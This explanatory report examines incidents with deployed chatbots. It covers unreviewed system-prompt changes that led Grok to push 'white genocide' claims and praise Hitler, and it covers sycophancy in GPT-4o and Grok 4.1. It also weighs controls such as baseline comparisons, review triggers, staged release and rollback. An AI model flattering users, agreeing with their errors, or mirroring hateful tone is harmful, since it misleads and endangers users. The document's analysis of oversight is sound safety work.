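At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about business software. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the fault lasted a few hours and xAI did not explain how the person had gained such access. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident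 in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* notes.

xAI promised three controls: publishing its system prompts on the website GitHub, additional checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code had added outdated instructions to Grok's input. These told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, to be engaging, and to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok then tended to reinforce any hate speech in a discussion. Staff identified the harmful lines through experiments such as removing parts of the instructions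 and checking how the replies changed.

The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Over the 4 July weekend, it had deliberately told Grok in its published prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. That change may have contributed too, and nobody outside xAI could repeat the company's experiments on the full system.

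### What the three readings would have caught

| Change | Fixed limit | As-approved baseline | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April | Needed a limit on sycophancy, which OpenAI lacked | Needed a sycophancy test and a better baseline than the March version | A compute trigger would probably have missed it |
| Grok, May | Could have caught it in live replies | Could have caught it with ordinary questions | Someone bypassed the review |
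| Grok, July | Could have caught it in tests with the full instructions | Could have caught it with hostile discussions | A trigger for prompt edits might have missed the code change |

A fixed limit on sycophancy might have stopped both the March and April versions of GPT-4o. Comparing the two versions would have shown only the increase from March to April. OpenAI did compare the new version with the old one, but it measured how much users liked them, and users liked the new one more.

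OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update before release, so another review with the same tests would have added little. A trigger based on the kind of change could have helped, such as a rule requiring sycophancy tests whenever OpenAI rewarded the model for user approval.

None of the readings would stop an employee who can skip the procedure. For the May change to Grok, xAI first needed a technical barrier to stop anyone from deploying an unreviewed prompt. After that, even a crude baseline comparison would have worked. If xAI had asked Grok 100 everyday questions with the old prompt and again with the new one, the sudden references to South African politics would have been hard to miss.

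The July fault was harder to catch because the changed code was separate from the behaviour it affected, much as MCAS made an old sensor more dangerous. Publishing the prompt helps only if the published text is everything that reaches the model. A safer trigger would check the complete instructions for changes just before the model receives them and require a review of any that are unexplained. The tests would also need to include discussions that already contain extremist posts, since Grok was copying the tone of what it read.

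### Alternatives to full re-evaluation

A developer could reply that nobody can repeat a full safety evaluation after every edit. If an evaluation takes three weeks and the prompt changes every week, the company will never finish evaluating one version before the next arrives. A strict rule would also delay repairs. It would have held back OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt change while millions of people kept using the flattering version.

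This is a good argument against running every test, but it does not justify running tests that don't suit the change. A developer can choose sycophancy tests for a new reward signal, a replay of old conversations for a prompt edit, and hacking tests for a new tool. Some of these take little effort to run. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a sycophancy test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for instance that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. The score is the share of questions on which the model agrees with the wrong answer. Software can ask 1,000 such questions before each release.

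However, a model could pass this test and still encourage a delusion or praise a terrible business plan. Choosing tests by type of change also requires someone to predict what the change will affect, and the insecure-code experiment showed how wrong such predictions can be. Running a short set of broad tests on every update, with additional tests for particular changes, would reduce this risk without requiring a full evaluation.

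*Staged release*, which gives an update to a small share of users first, can reveal problems that nobody predicted. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, it probably won't show up in a trial with 1,000 people, while a release to five million should produce about 50 cases. But the developer has to look for those cases, and some harms, such as emotional dependence, may take weeks to appear.

xAI released Grok 4.1 in stages between 1 and 14 November 2025. xAI (2025) describes continuous blind comparisons on live traffic, and TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* reports that the new version won 64.78 per cent of them. In xAI's own sycophancy test, however, the new version gave in on 19 per cent of questions when it reasoned first and 23 per cent when it did not, compared with 7 per cent for Grok 4. xAI released it anyway. As with GPT-4o, users preferred a version that was more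 likely to agree with their mistakes.

Withdrawing a faulty change quickly limits the damage from problems that tests and trials miss. This worked for all three faulty changes, within hours for Grok and days for GPT-4o. Changing the prompt can also serve as a quick, temporary fix. When Grok 4 began searching for Musk's opinions before answering questions, xAI changed the prompt while it worked on the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

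But withdrawal works only if someone notices the fault and there is a safe version to restore. Users noticed the flattery in the April version of GPT-4o because it was absurd, while the March version, whose flattery was less obvious, stayed in use. Developers also cannot withdraw models with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss.

### What developers now publish

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the usual public report on safety tests (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company published one in August and has since compared new versions with old ones. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), sycophancy rises from 0.01 to 0.04 per cent and dishonesty under pressure from 0.67 to 1.90 per cent. Both increases would fail a strict as-approved baseline, though the new rates remain low. The 19 per cent sycophancy rate xAI reported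 for Grok 4.1 is not comparable because xAI used a different test in 2025.

OpenAI has gone further by publishing results for updates that keep the same model name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model on 15 August with the version released on 3 October. The scores are the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules, on deliberately difficult test cases:

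| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The emotional reliance and mental health tests did not exist in August, so OpenAI ran them on the old version later. It published the scores 24 days after releasing the update. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* for the GPT-5.1 models confirms that both tests had become part of the company's review before release.

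OpenAI has since released another update to its chatbot's tone despite lower scores in such comparisons. GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, was meant to make conversations smoother, a purpose much like that of the failed GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* reports that the score for sexual content fell from 92.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 Instant to 86.6 per cent, and the score for self-harm from 92.3 to 89.5 per cent.

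OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* compares the next version with GPT-5.3 Instant and finds no significant difference in most categories. That comparison cannot show whether the new model recovered what GPT-5.3 Instant had lost. OpenAI would also have to compare the new model with GPT-5.2 Instant.

Outsiders still learn less about prompt changes. xAI posted the wording of its July 2025 prompt fixes on GitHub (Willison, 2025), but the wording does not show how Grok's replies will change. The New York Times had to run its own tests on successive versions of Grok. It found that by 11 July updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half the questions, mostly through simple prompt changes, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.
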